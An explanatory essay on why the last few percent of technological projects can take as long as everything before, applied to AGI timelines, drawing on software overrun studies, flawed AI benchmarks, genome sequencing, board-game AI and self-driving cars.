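# The last-stretch problem in technological progress and the timing of AGI

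## What the claim says and what the percentages measure

The ninety-ninety rule is a programmers' joke about unfinished software. It says that the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the development time, and the remaining 10% takes "the other 90 percent". The rule is folklore, and its percentages don't come from measurements. Tom Cargill of Bell Labs usually gets the credit. The rule reached a wide audience as the "Rule of Credibility" in Jon Bentley's column *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, published in Communications of the ACM in September 1985. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, lists it as the *Ninety-Ninety Rule*. Bentley had asked readers for advice short enough to fit on a bumper sticker. He credited most sayings to whoever sent them in and told readers to take all of them with a grain of salt.

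Taken literally, the two 90% figures add up to 180% of the schedule. A team with a ten-month plan spends nine months on the first 90% of the code, as expected, and then another nine months on the rest. It has two separate problems: the last tenth of the code took nine times as long per line as the rest, and the project is eight months late.

The last stretch is the phase between having a system that mostly works and having one that meets the full requirement. The general claim is that this phase takes at least as long as all the work before it.

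The idea entered the debate on artificial general intelligence (AGI) largely through self-driving cars. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he based his expectations on Tesla's cars. A Tesla's driving made it look "like it does everything", but it still had a long way to go in reliability, and he thought language models might be in a similar place. If AI had disappointed economically by 2030, his best guess at the reason would be unreliability, though he did not expect that outcome. Andrej Karpathy, who had led Tesla's self-driving work, made the same comparison to Patel in October 2025 and called the climb in reliability a "march of nines". By then *vale's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, had asked whether the long last 1% would come before AGI, before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or before both,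 and had sketched a few possibilities. In one, progress stays steady until the last 1% and then explodes. In another, the explosion carries AI to 99% and the last 1% is slow. Opinion on when AGI will arrive has since shifted considerably. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, recounts how scepticism in 2025 gave way in early 2026 to many experts predicting that AI would very soon be accelerating its own development.

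### Four terms

AGI is AI that does virtually all cognitive work at least as well as human experts. A system that wrote better software than any engineer but could not audit a company's accounts as well as a good accountant would not qualify. Many people set the bar lower. Sutskever said in the same interview that the average college undergraduate is an AGI, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the abilities of a well-educated adult. A lower bar makes the date of AGI earlier and removes part of the last stretch, so two people can disagree about both while agreeing on the facts.

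Takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up its own development so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. For example, takeoff would be under way if AI systems took over a laboratory's research and began making a year's worth of progress every month. People disagree about whether AGI would cause takeoff. Karpathy told Patel that he expects economic growth to stay at 2%, as it did with computers and the internet. Patel thought growth would jump, because AI that can truly replace human workers adds to the supply of labour.

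A nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. Software that gets 100 of every 1,000 invoices wrong succeeds 90% of the time and has one nine. If it gets 10 wrong, it has two nines (99%), and if it gets 1 wrong, it has three (99.9%). In general, a system with failure rate *e* has −log₁₀ *e* nines, which need not be a whole number.

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The organisation METR measures how well AI handles long tasks. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from early 2026. Its 50% time horizon was therefore about five hours. Its 80% time horizon would be shorter, since it could reach that success rate only on easier tasks.

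### Four meanings of "the last few percent"

People who talk about the last few percent of a technology may be measuring any of at least four things: the share of a test that a system passes, the share of occasions it handles without failure, the share of distinct tasks it covers, or the share of the planned work that its developers have done.

An imaginary system answers customers' emails for an electricity company. Customers write about 200 kinds of problem. The system can handle the 80 most common kinds, which make up 96% of the emails, and it answers 99% of those correctly. The developers test it on 500 sample emails, all of common kinds, and they budgeted 50 engineer-months for the project.

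| Scale | What the developers count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a test passed | 495 of 500 sample emails | 99% |
| Share of occasions handled without failure | 9,504 of 10,000 emails received | 95% |
| Share of planned work done | 35 of 50 engineer-months | 70% |
| Share of distinct tasks covered | 80 of 200 kinds of problem | 40% |

All four results describe the same system on the same day. The 95% and the 40% are so far apart because the other 120 kinds of problem are each rare, at about one email in 3,000, and together make up only 4% of emails. Suppose the developers add two kinds a week, starting with the most common. They need 40 weeks to reach 95% of emails and another 60 weeks to cover the remaining kinds, which adds four percentage points. The last stretch takes longer than everything before it, even though the developers work at the same pace throughout and no kind of email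 is harder than any other.

The share of planned work is the least stable of these scales because the plan itself can grow. If the developers discover that disputes over shared meters need legal checks, and add 20 engineer-months for them, the project drops from 70% done to 50%, even though the system answers as many emails as before. Plans tend to grow in this way because a plan based on a system's ostensible purpose leaves out most of the other work. According to a line from Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University in Bentley's column, less than a tenth of a system's code serves that purpose, and the rest is data validation, input and output, and other housekeeping.

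Equal shares can also differ in difficulty. Marc Donner of IBM estimated in the same column that 80% of his bugs were syntax errors, 80% of the rest were trivial logic errors, and 80% of what remained were pointer errors. The last 0.8% were the hard ones. A programmer who had fixed all the others would be 99.2% finished by bug count but would still have every hard bug left to fix.

The choice of averaging method can greatly change a real AI system's total score. Hendrycks and colleagues divided intelligence into ten broad abilities, weighted them equally, and gave GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, a total of 57%. It had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, averaged the same ten scores in several ways. The ordinary average was 58% after rounding. The geometric mean,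 which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, was 16%, and the harmonic mean, which the weakest scores dominate, was 0%. Fourati's preferred measure, which averages over the whole range between the harmonic and the ordinary mean, was 24%. Even the 16% is a little artificial, because the geometric mean of any set of scores that includes a zero is zero, and Fourati had replaced the zero with one in a million.

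These are choices about how much one weakness should lower the overall score. The ordinary average is right if strength in mathematics makes up for having no lasting memory, but if a system without memory cannot hold down a job at all, the right measure is closer to the minimum. Fourati also tried raising the memory score from 0% to 30% and leaving the other nine scores alone. This raises the ordinary average by three points and the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. Hendrycks and colleagues, who used the ordinary average, conceded that a system scoring 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it.

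If AGI means AI that can do virtually all cognitive work, progress toward it should be measured by how many distinct tasks AI can do. Most published figures for AI instead measure the share of a test passed, so a model that scores 95% may be near AGI or far from it.

### Steady progress that looks like a slowdown

Suppose a system fails half the time in its first year, and that its error rate halves every year from then on.

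| Year | Accuracy | Gain in points | Nines | Steps in a row at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 25 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 6.25 | 1.2 | 10.7 |

The researchers behind the system have halved its error rate every year. Each halving adds 0.3 of a nine, so the progress is a straight line on a chart of the logarithm of the error rate. On a chart of accuracy, the same progress seems to be slowing as it nears a limit, because each year's gain is half the previous year's. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so equal proportional cuts in the error produce smaller and smaller gains.

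The formula for the last column comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which makes the same point about language models. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, it gets *t* steps right in a row with probability *p*ᵗ. Setting that equal to a required success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the longest task it can manage, *H* = ln *s* / ln *p*. In the table, *H* roughly doubles every year while the gains in accuracy shrink. Somebody who pays for long tasks would therefore see rapid improvement even while short-task accuracy appeared to be levelling out.

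The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed and that one mistake ruins the whole task. Sinha and colleagues tested how well this holds. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named words one at a time and had the models keep a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy at each step fell as the run went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem with earlier mistakes. So the formula is a better guide to the shape of the curve than to how any particular model will perform.

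The slow finish is as real as the steady progress on the logarithmic scale, and its length depends on the percentage users require. The system in the table takes a little over two years to climb from 50% to 90%. Reaching 95% takes one more year. Going from 90% to 99.99% means cutting the error a thousandfold, which takes ten years even though the error keeps halving every year. That is over four times as long as the climb from 50% to 90%.

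### When the last points are faulty questions

A score can also level off because the remaining questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model reads a report of a problem in real software and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. By early 2026 the best score had taken six months to rise from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looked like a last stretch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of them turned out to have faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a perfect programmer. In one task, the hidden tests called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions, so a correct fix that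 used any other name failed.

That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the test. A system that could do every sound task and had never been exposed to the answers would score around 84%, and the leading models were three points below that. Some of them had been exposed to answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of these its written reasoning drew on release notes for the software. A stall just below 84% is therefore not evidence that coding ability had stalled, and any rise beyond 84% would mostly reflect memorized answers.

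OpenAI told developers to use a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. Top scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some hidden tests rejected good fixes, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. By that estimate, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, because the sound ones made up only 70% of the test.

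Test-makers are poor at estimating what share of their problems is faulty before they check. FrontierMath is a collection of research-level mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch AI wrote *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be safe. Its June 2026 revision, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42%, correcting 135 problems and deleting 12. Auditors can also disagree about the same exam. In Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the company FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were faulty (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, 2025), while Scale AI, which helped make the exam, did its own check and found 18%.

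### Slow by a scale, slow by the calendar, slower than forecast

"The last few percent are slow" can mean that each further point on a scale takes longer to gain than the one before. This is true of the halving example when progress is measured in percentage points but not when it is measured in nines, so the claim is empty until someone names the scale and justifies the choice.

The claim can also be that many years pass between the system that mostly works and the one that meets the requirement. That number of years is the same whatever scale is used to measure progress. The wait can be long because progress actually slows, or because progress is steady but the requirement is strict, as in the ten years from 90% to 99.99%.

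The claim can also be about forecasts, that the finish takes longer than people expected. Beside Cargill's maxim, the Jargon File prints one purely of this kind from Douglas Hartree, an early British computer scientist, who held that the time left until a project's completion "tends to become constant". Progress can also be faster than forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that a forecast its author had made about a month earlier was too low. The median guess had been that the best 50% time horizon on software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, somewhat above the long-run trend.

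Cargill's imaginary project is slow in all three senses, which is probably why people who quote him seldom separate them. Anyone forecasting the date of AGI has to. Learning that last stretches take ten years is a reason to add time to a forecast that drew a straight line through the early gains in accuracy, but not to one that already allowed ten years for the last stretch.

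## Slow and fast finishes in engineering, software and science

Most evidence for slow finishes is anecdotal. The studies with proper samples measure how far projects ran past their plans, which is a little different, and the largest of them gives a more mixed picture than the anecdotes do. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 information technology projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. Both estimated and actual costs were available for 4,677 of them. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, and overruns were about as common as underruns. The mean ratio was 1.8, because a minority of projects went far over budget. The worst had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

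Overruns above twice the budget follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. Among projects that cost more than twice their budget, the share that went past *x* times the budget is (*x*/2) to the power −1.3, according to the fitted curve. So about 41% of them cost more than four times the budget, and about 12% more than ten times.

The formula implies that a project already in trouble has an even chance of eventually costing at least 1.7 times what it has already spent. At twice its budget, it has an even chance of needing at least another 1.4 budgets, and at four times its budget, another 2.8. Hartree's maxim that the time left tends to become constant would be too optimistic here, because the likely remainder grows with what the project has already spent. Schedule overruns follow a similar but less extreme pattern. For the 962 projects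 with usable dates, the fitted curve implies that about a quarter of those that ran more than 8% late took over twice as long as planned.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the extreme cases arise because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. They simulated projects with 300 components, about half unconnected and one connected to 75 others. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component overran by a random amount, every component that depended on it overran by the same amount, and so on down the chain. The total costs followed a power law about as steep as the one for real projects, so dependence between parts can produce such a pattern. The simulation is weaker evidence that dependence produced the real pattern, because the power law began at nearly 29 times the budget in the simulated projects and at twice the budget in the real ones.

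The true record is probably somewhat worse than the sample. Only 29 of the 367 firms approached shared their data, and these may well be the better-run ones. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects, because organizations seldom keep final figures for them. A bigger limitation for studying slow finishes is that the totals do not show when delays occurred. A project that took twice as long as planned may have been slow from its first week or stalled at the end.

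### Predictions made near the end

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, came closer to studying the last stretch, because they asked for forecasts when the work was nearly over. People commit the planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979, when they believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. The researchers telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. The students predicted an average of 33.9 days but took an average of 55.5, or 64% longer, and only 11 of the 37 met their own date. Slightly more than half also missed the date they had given on the assumption that everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the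 true gap was larger.

Students who expected to take longer than their classmates tended to do so, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A supervisor who knew the group's record could have removed much of the error by multiplying every estimate by about 1.6. The students themselves seem not to have used such a record. People making a forecast tend to picture the steps ahead and blame earlier delays on circumstances they don't expect to recur. When Buehler and colleagues told another group to connect their past experience with their prediction, the optimism disappeared. People who forecast somebody else's completion time overestimated it.

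*Backward planning*, a later paper, lists personal, academic and work-related tasks in which researchers have found the same underestimation. This is good evidence that people's own projects finish later than they expect, but not that the work slows down. A student who expected to write three pages a day, but wrote two a day to the end, would also finish late.

### The 90% syndrome

*Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) defines the syndrome as a project reaching about 90% completion on schedule, then stalling and finishing after about twice the planned time. A senior manager at one company told Ford and Sterman that its products took 225% of the projected time on average, with a standard deviation of 85%, so the company could predict a finish "plus or minus a project".

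Their explanation is based on undiscovered rework, which is work counted as finished even though it has faults nobody has found yet. Teams find many of these faults only when they join the parts and test them together, late in the project.

A small example shows how this can produce a stall. A team plans to write 100 software modules in ten weeks, at ten a week. Half the modules it writes contain a fault. Nobody tests anything until 90 modules exist, because there are too few to join together before then. From week 10, the testers find five faulty modules a week. Repairing a module takes twice as long as writing one, so the team spends the whole week repairing those five. The last ten modules connect the others, so the team cannot write them until the first 90 work.

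| End of week | Modules reported as done | Modules that really work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 15 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 |
| 9 | 90 | 45 |
| 12 | 90 | 60 |
| 15 | 90 | 75 |
| 18 | 90 | 90 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 |

At the end of week 9 the manager sees 90% and expects to finish in a week, but eleven weeks remain. The reported figure then stays at 90% for nine weeks, because each week the team takes five modules off the count after finding faults in them and puts five back after repairing them. The team never slows down, adding five working modules every week from the first to the last. In week 19 it writes the final ten modules, and in week 20 it repairs the five faulty ones.

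Two mistakes produce the surprise. The plan left no time for repairs, which made a 20-week job look like a 10-week one. The progress count then treated faulty modules as finished, which hid the bad plan for nine weeks. Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, found much the same causes by simulating a NASA software project. People underestimated the work, and poor visibility kept them from measuring progress accurately. If the manager in the example could have tested modules as they were written, they would have seen 15 working ones after three weeks and could have correctly forecast that the job would finish in week 20.

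Real teams also slow down. Ford and Sterman followed two chip projects, which they call Rattlesnake and Python. Rattlesnake was planned to take 34 weeks, with no steps repeated, and was 79% complete at its deadline. Tests of the prototype then revealed major problems, tests of a second prototype revealed more, and the engineers finished in week 81. Python was 73% complete at its deadline in week 39. Its progress then fell from 1.8% to 0.9% a week, and the project ended in week 69. Rattlesnake's last 21% took 47 weeks, longer than the first 79%. Python's last 27% took 30 weeks, compared with 39 for the rest, so one of the two main examples of the syndrome falls short of the ninety-ninety rule.

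A fault found late takes more work to fix than the same fault found early, because other people have built on it. If testers trace a short circuit in a prototype to the design, the designers must correct the design, and colleagues must then redo the layout, the masks and the prototype before anyone can test again. In the simulation of the Python project, total work including repairs came to 155% of the nominal scope. Ford and Sterman think extra staff would not have helped much, because each step takes a minimum time and the steps must be done in sequence.

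Starting later phases before earlier ones are complete saves time but leaves more faults in the finished product. Raising this overlap by half shortened the simulated project by 22%, but a second increase of the same size saved only another 6%. The first increase also raised the faults left in the product from 5% to 6.7% of the project's scope. Engineers had less reliable information to check their work against, and later phases went ahead before earlier mistakes were found. The companion paper *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes developers who make this worse by deliberately hiding known problems from managers and colleagues.

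Part of the last stretch is an error of measurement and forecasting, which earlier testing would remove even if engineers worked no faster. The rest is real delay, which earlier testing would also reduce. Ford and Sterman call the syndrome common in software, construction, consumer electronics and semiconductors, but their detailed evidence comes from two chips, and Abdel-Hamid's comes from one NASA project.

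### The human genome

Sequencing of the human genome finished quickly by one requirement and very slowly by another. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish by the end of 2005 for about $3 billion. In June 2000 its scientists announced a working draft that covered 90% of the gene-containing part of the genome and had about 150,000 gaps. In April 2003 they declared the project complete. The sequence now covered 99% of the gene-containing part, with fewer than 400 gaps, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), a press release from NHGRI, the institute that led the American side. The project had finished more than two years early and had cost $2.7 billion. Robert Waterston, who headed one of the large sequencing centres, said that the final 10% had been the biggest challenge, according to Genome Biology's *Human genome project completed*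 (2003), but it took less than three of the project's thirteen years.

That 99% left out most of the densely packed, repetitive DNA, including the middles of the chromosomes. About 8% of the whole genome was missing until 2022.

The obstacle was repetitive DNA. No machine can read a chromosome from end to end, so scientists read many short pieces and have a computer fit them together where their ends overlap. If the same sequence repeats over a distance longer than any one piece, the pieces fit equally well in many places. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a jigsaw puzzle with a large stretch of blue sky. The project also relied on bacteria to copy the DNA before reading it, and some regions would not copy reliably. Francis Collins, who led NHGRI, told Genome Biology in 2003 that the institute had been funding attempts to solve this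 for several years and that none had produced a working method.

Some scientists kept using the methods they had. Chromosome 22 was the first to reach the finished standard, in 1999, with 11 gaps remaining. *Finishing the finished human chromosome 22 sequence* (Cole, McCann and colleagues, 2008) describes how eight of them were closed. The group was assigned seven gaps. It first searched the stored DNA fragments again and worked inward from the edges of each gap, one fragment at a time. This added a good deal of sequence but closed only one gap. The group then searched the chimpanzee genome and other data for sequences likely to lie inside the remaining gaps, and used these as starting points for copying the missing human DNA directly. That closed five more. The seventh stayed open because repeats bordered it. Work on the whole chromosome added roughly one million letters of new sequence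 in about nine years.

The reference genome scientists used before 2022 still had 151 million unknown letters. A single effort working at the pace of the chromosome 22 work would have taken more than a thousand years to read them, even if they had been no harder to read than the earlier ones.

New machines that read longer stretches of DNA sped up the work. The first human genome sequenced with long reads let researchers close or extend 55% of the gaps then remaining, according to *Unraveling the hidden complexity of cancer through long-read sequencing*. Long reads from two companies complemented each other. Oxford Nanopore's longest reads ran to more than 100,000 letters, enough to span many repeats, but contained many errors. PacBio later offered reads of about 20,000 letters with an error rate of 0.1%, accurate enough to tell nearly identical repeats apart. In 2019 scientists founded the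 Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, named after the caps at the ends of chromosomes. *Telomere-to-telomere assembly of a complete human X chromosome* presented the first human chromosome without gaps in 2020. Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, did the same for every chromosome except Y.

The last gaps in the human genome mainly had to wait for long-read sequencing. Nurk and colleagues describe progress on them before long reads as limited, and counting closed gaps can overstate it. *Closing Human Reference Genome Gaps*, from 2020, closed 132 gaps by comparing 17 genome assemblies, but this added only 2.2 million letters, whereas the consortium added nearly 200 million. The paper also noted that reads were still too short to span the middles of the chromosomes.

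During the wait, engineers had to make long reads accurate, and the consortium had to write new software to assemble them. Effort on the gaps had also dropped after 2003, when NHGRI announced that closing them would take individual research projects and new technologies instead of another industrial-scale programme. A 2010 forecast that extrapolated the rate of gap closing would have been wrong by centuries, because the finish date depended on when the new machines became good enough.

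Even the 2022 sequence was slightly incomplete. It lacked the Y chromosome, which followed a year later. In three regions made up of long runs of near-identical genes, the scientists could not determine the order of the copies from the reads, so they arranged them artificially. The goal has since grown from one genome to many. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* describes a project that assembled both sets of chromosomes from 65 people and completed 39% of the chromosomes end to end.

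### Board games and image recognition

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, has estimated how long machines took to get from weak human play to better than the best human. The board game figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), and from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the human range for it runs from untrained to trained people.

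| Task | Bottom of the human range | Top of the human range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| Recognizing images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The requirement in the board games was to beat the best players in the world, and a program that played a whole game at a beginner's level still had nearly all of the improvement to make. Counting such a program as "mostly working" makes the board games look like slow finishes. Chess programs reached that level almost as soon as they existed, so everything after 1957 would be part of the last stretch.

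Chess programs improved about as fast after passing the best humans as they had on average before. Chess players have Elo ratings, in which equal differences in rating stand for equal odds of winning. The best program rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, just above Garry Kasparov's 2851, an average gain of 43 points a year. By 2020 the best program had reached 3558, an average gain of 47 points a year since 2006. The early rating comes from an unsourced graph, and the later ones come from a computer rating list that need not match the human scale exactly, but neither problem could easily hide a severe slowdown. Only nine of the 49 years passed between the computer Deep Blue's match win over Kasparov in 1997 and the first program rated above any human.

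Go had a faster finish. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, January 2015) described Go programs as close to the best humans but not yet there. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, and by October a new version had won 89 of 100 games against the one that played him. Draughts is harder to judge. The program Chinook became champion in 1994 when Marion Tinsley withdrew from their match because of illness after six draws, and it never beat him in a completed match. Perfect play, a much stricter requirement than beating people, took another 13 years. In 2007 researchers proved that both sides can force a draw from the opening position.

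Image recognition is another case where the choice of scale creates a slow finish. In the annual ImageNet contest, a program had five guesses at what each photograph showed. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. The yearly gain fell from about 6.5 to 3.6 percentage points between the first period and the second, but measured in nines it rose from 0.13 to 0.18. srconstantin (2017) first wrote in *performance trends in ai* that progress in image recognition was slowing, then added a correction saying that it had been roughly steady on a logarithmic scale from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012.

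Programs crossed the human range on this test in three years, which is less impressive than it looks because the range was narrow. The lower end was the median score of five people, including friends of the researchers, and the upper end was the better score from two trained volunteers. Programs had also taken more than 14 years to reach the lower end.

Grace cautiously inferred from the board games that if AI usually moves through the human range slowly in single skills, general AI should also take some time to get from the least skilled paid work to AI research. Combining many slow climbs, she reasoned, would not obviously produce a fast one. Among her reasons for doubt was that doubling the hardware made chess programs only 30 to 60 Elo points stronger, while a very rough calculation suggested about 300 points for a doubling in brain size. Her argument concerns the length of the whole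 climb, and in chess and Go the final stretch was not what made the climb long.

### Why nobody knows the base rate

People mostly talk about the last stretch of a project when it was slow. They constantly mention self-driving cars and the Sydney Opera House, which many people regard as the champion of planning disasters, according to Buehler and colleagues. The opera house was originally expected to open in 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. People rarely mention IT projects that finish as planned, although about half of those in the large sample cost no more than their estimates.

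This kind of selection can make slow finishes seem far more common than they are. If 100 of 1,000 projects finish slowly, and people retell half of those and 1% of the others, they will tell 50 stories about slow finishes and 9 about ordinary ones. A listener would conclude that about 85% of projects finish slowly, when the true figure is 10%.

Selection also creates a bias in the other direction. A list of completed projects leaves out technologies that developers abandoned at 80%, which include some of the worst last stretches. Nobody has measured either bias, and the two may not cancel out.

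The claim behind the ninety-ninety rule is easy to test on a single case by dividing the time from "mostly works" to "meets the full requirement" by all the time before it. The claim holds for that case if the result is at least one.

| Case | Mostly works | Meets the requirement | Time after ÷ time before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rattlesnake chip | 79% done, week 34 | week 81 | 1.4 |
| Python chip | 73% done, week 39 | week 69 | 0.8 |
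| Genome, project's own standard | draft, 2000 | 2003 | 0.3 |
| Genome, every chromosome except Y | draft, 2000 | 2022 | 2.2 |
| Chess | beats the champion, 1997 | rated above every human, 2006 | 0.2 |

The ratio for the genome can be above or below one, depending on the requirement. The other ratios depend just as much on where "mostly works" begins. The five rows were chosen because good records exist for them, so they cannot establish a rate.

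A fair sample would start from a list made before anyone knew how the projects would turn out, such as every product that a group of firms had under development in a given year. Somebody would have to write down each project's full requirement at the start and apply one rule for "mostly works", such as passing 90% of the final acceptance tests, so that nobody could change either standard after seeing the result. Abandoned and unfinished projects would stay in the sample, with the time they had taken so far as a minimum. The records would also need to include how many people were working on each project, because a finish can be slow simply because most of the team has left. Flyvbjerg and colleagues have a broad sample but only totals for each project, while Ford and Sterman have progress curves for just two chips. Combining the two kinds of record would mean asking firms when each project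 first seemed nearly done and when it ended.

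## Self-driving cars, from demonstration to service

People who expect a long last stretch before AGI cite self-driving cars more than any other technology. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University had a vehicle driving itself on roads in 1986. The public could first hail a car with nobody at the wheel in 2020, and only in Phoenix.

Some early demonstrations made self-driving cars look nearly finished. In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that his vehicle had driven itself along a motorway near Munich at 90 km/h. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon minivan steered itself for 98.2% of a 2,849-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while the researchers on board worked the pedals and steered for the remaining 50 miles or so. A taxi company still could not have sold rides in that minivan without a driver, because nobody knew in advance where a person would have to steer.

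DARPA, the US military's research agency, later ran three races for driverless vehicles. In the Mojave Desert in March 2004, the best entrant covered about 7 of 142 miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's won. In November 2007, six teams finished a course of mock city streets with other traffic, and Carnegie Mellon won. Google hired leaders of both winning teams for the project it started in 2009, which became Waymo. Around 2014, a friend who worked there took Andrej Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto. Karpathy told Patel that the car drove perfectly and that he had thought the technology was very close.

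Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public six years later. Its main rival was Cruise, owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

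Whether self-driving fits the ninety-ninety rule, with a ratio of at least one, depends on the dates chosen.

| Start | Mostly works | Time after ÷ time before, to Phoenix in 2020 | To ten US cities in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1995, cross-country trip | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 1986 | 2014, Palo Alto ride | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2009 | 2014, Palo Alto ride | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Karpathy would accept neither end date. He told Patel in October 2025 that self-driving was nowhere near done, because by "done" he means that people no longer need a driving licence.

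### Waymo and Tesla at the end of 2026

Waymo now provides over 500,000 paid driverless trips a week in 15 American cities, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. The figure was about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Growth has still fallen short of the company's goal for the end of 2026, which WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) reported as more than 1 million trips a week.

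Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them in the previous three months. Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, have each done a study comparing the cars' crashes with those of human drivers.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers | Difference |
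|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
| With any injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.7 | 3.8 | 82% fewer |

The IIHS rates come from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered 50 million driverless miles in four cities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

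Waymo's own figures cover more miles but need more caution. They leave out motorways, Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, and the comparison cannot adjust for some factors, such as the time of day, as Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out. Waymo also raises the human figure to allow for injury crashes unreported to the police, a correction that Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* gives as 32%. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would still have had roughly three quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

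Tesla started later and has a much shorter record. Its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By mid-October Tesla counted 3.11 million driverless miles since January and no injuries. On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles but did not say whether these include miles with a human supervisor (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Its fleet has grown from about a dozen cars in June 2025 to more than 1,300, most in Texas and Florida. The cars stay on slower streets. The median speed before impact was 1 mph across the 43 crashes in the federal file on Tesla's robotaxis (AutoGuide, *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*).

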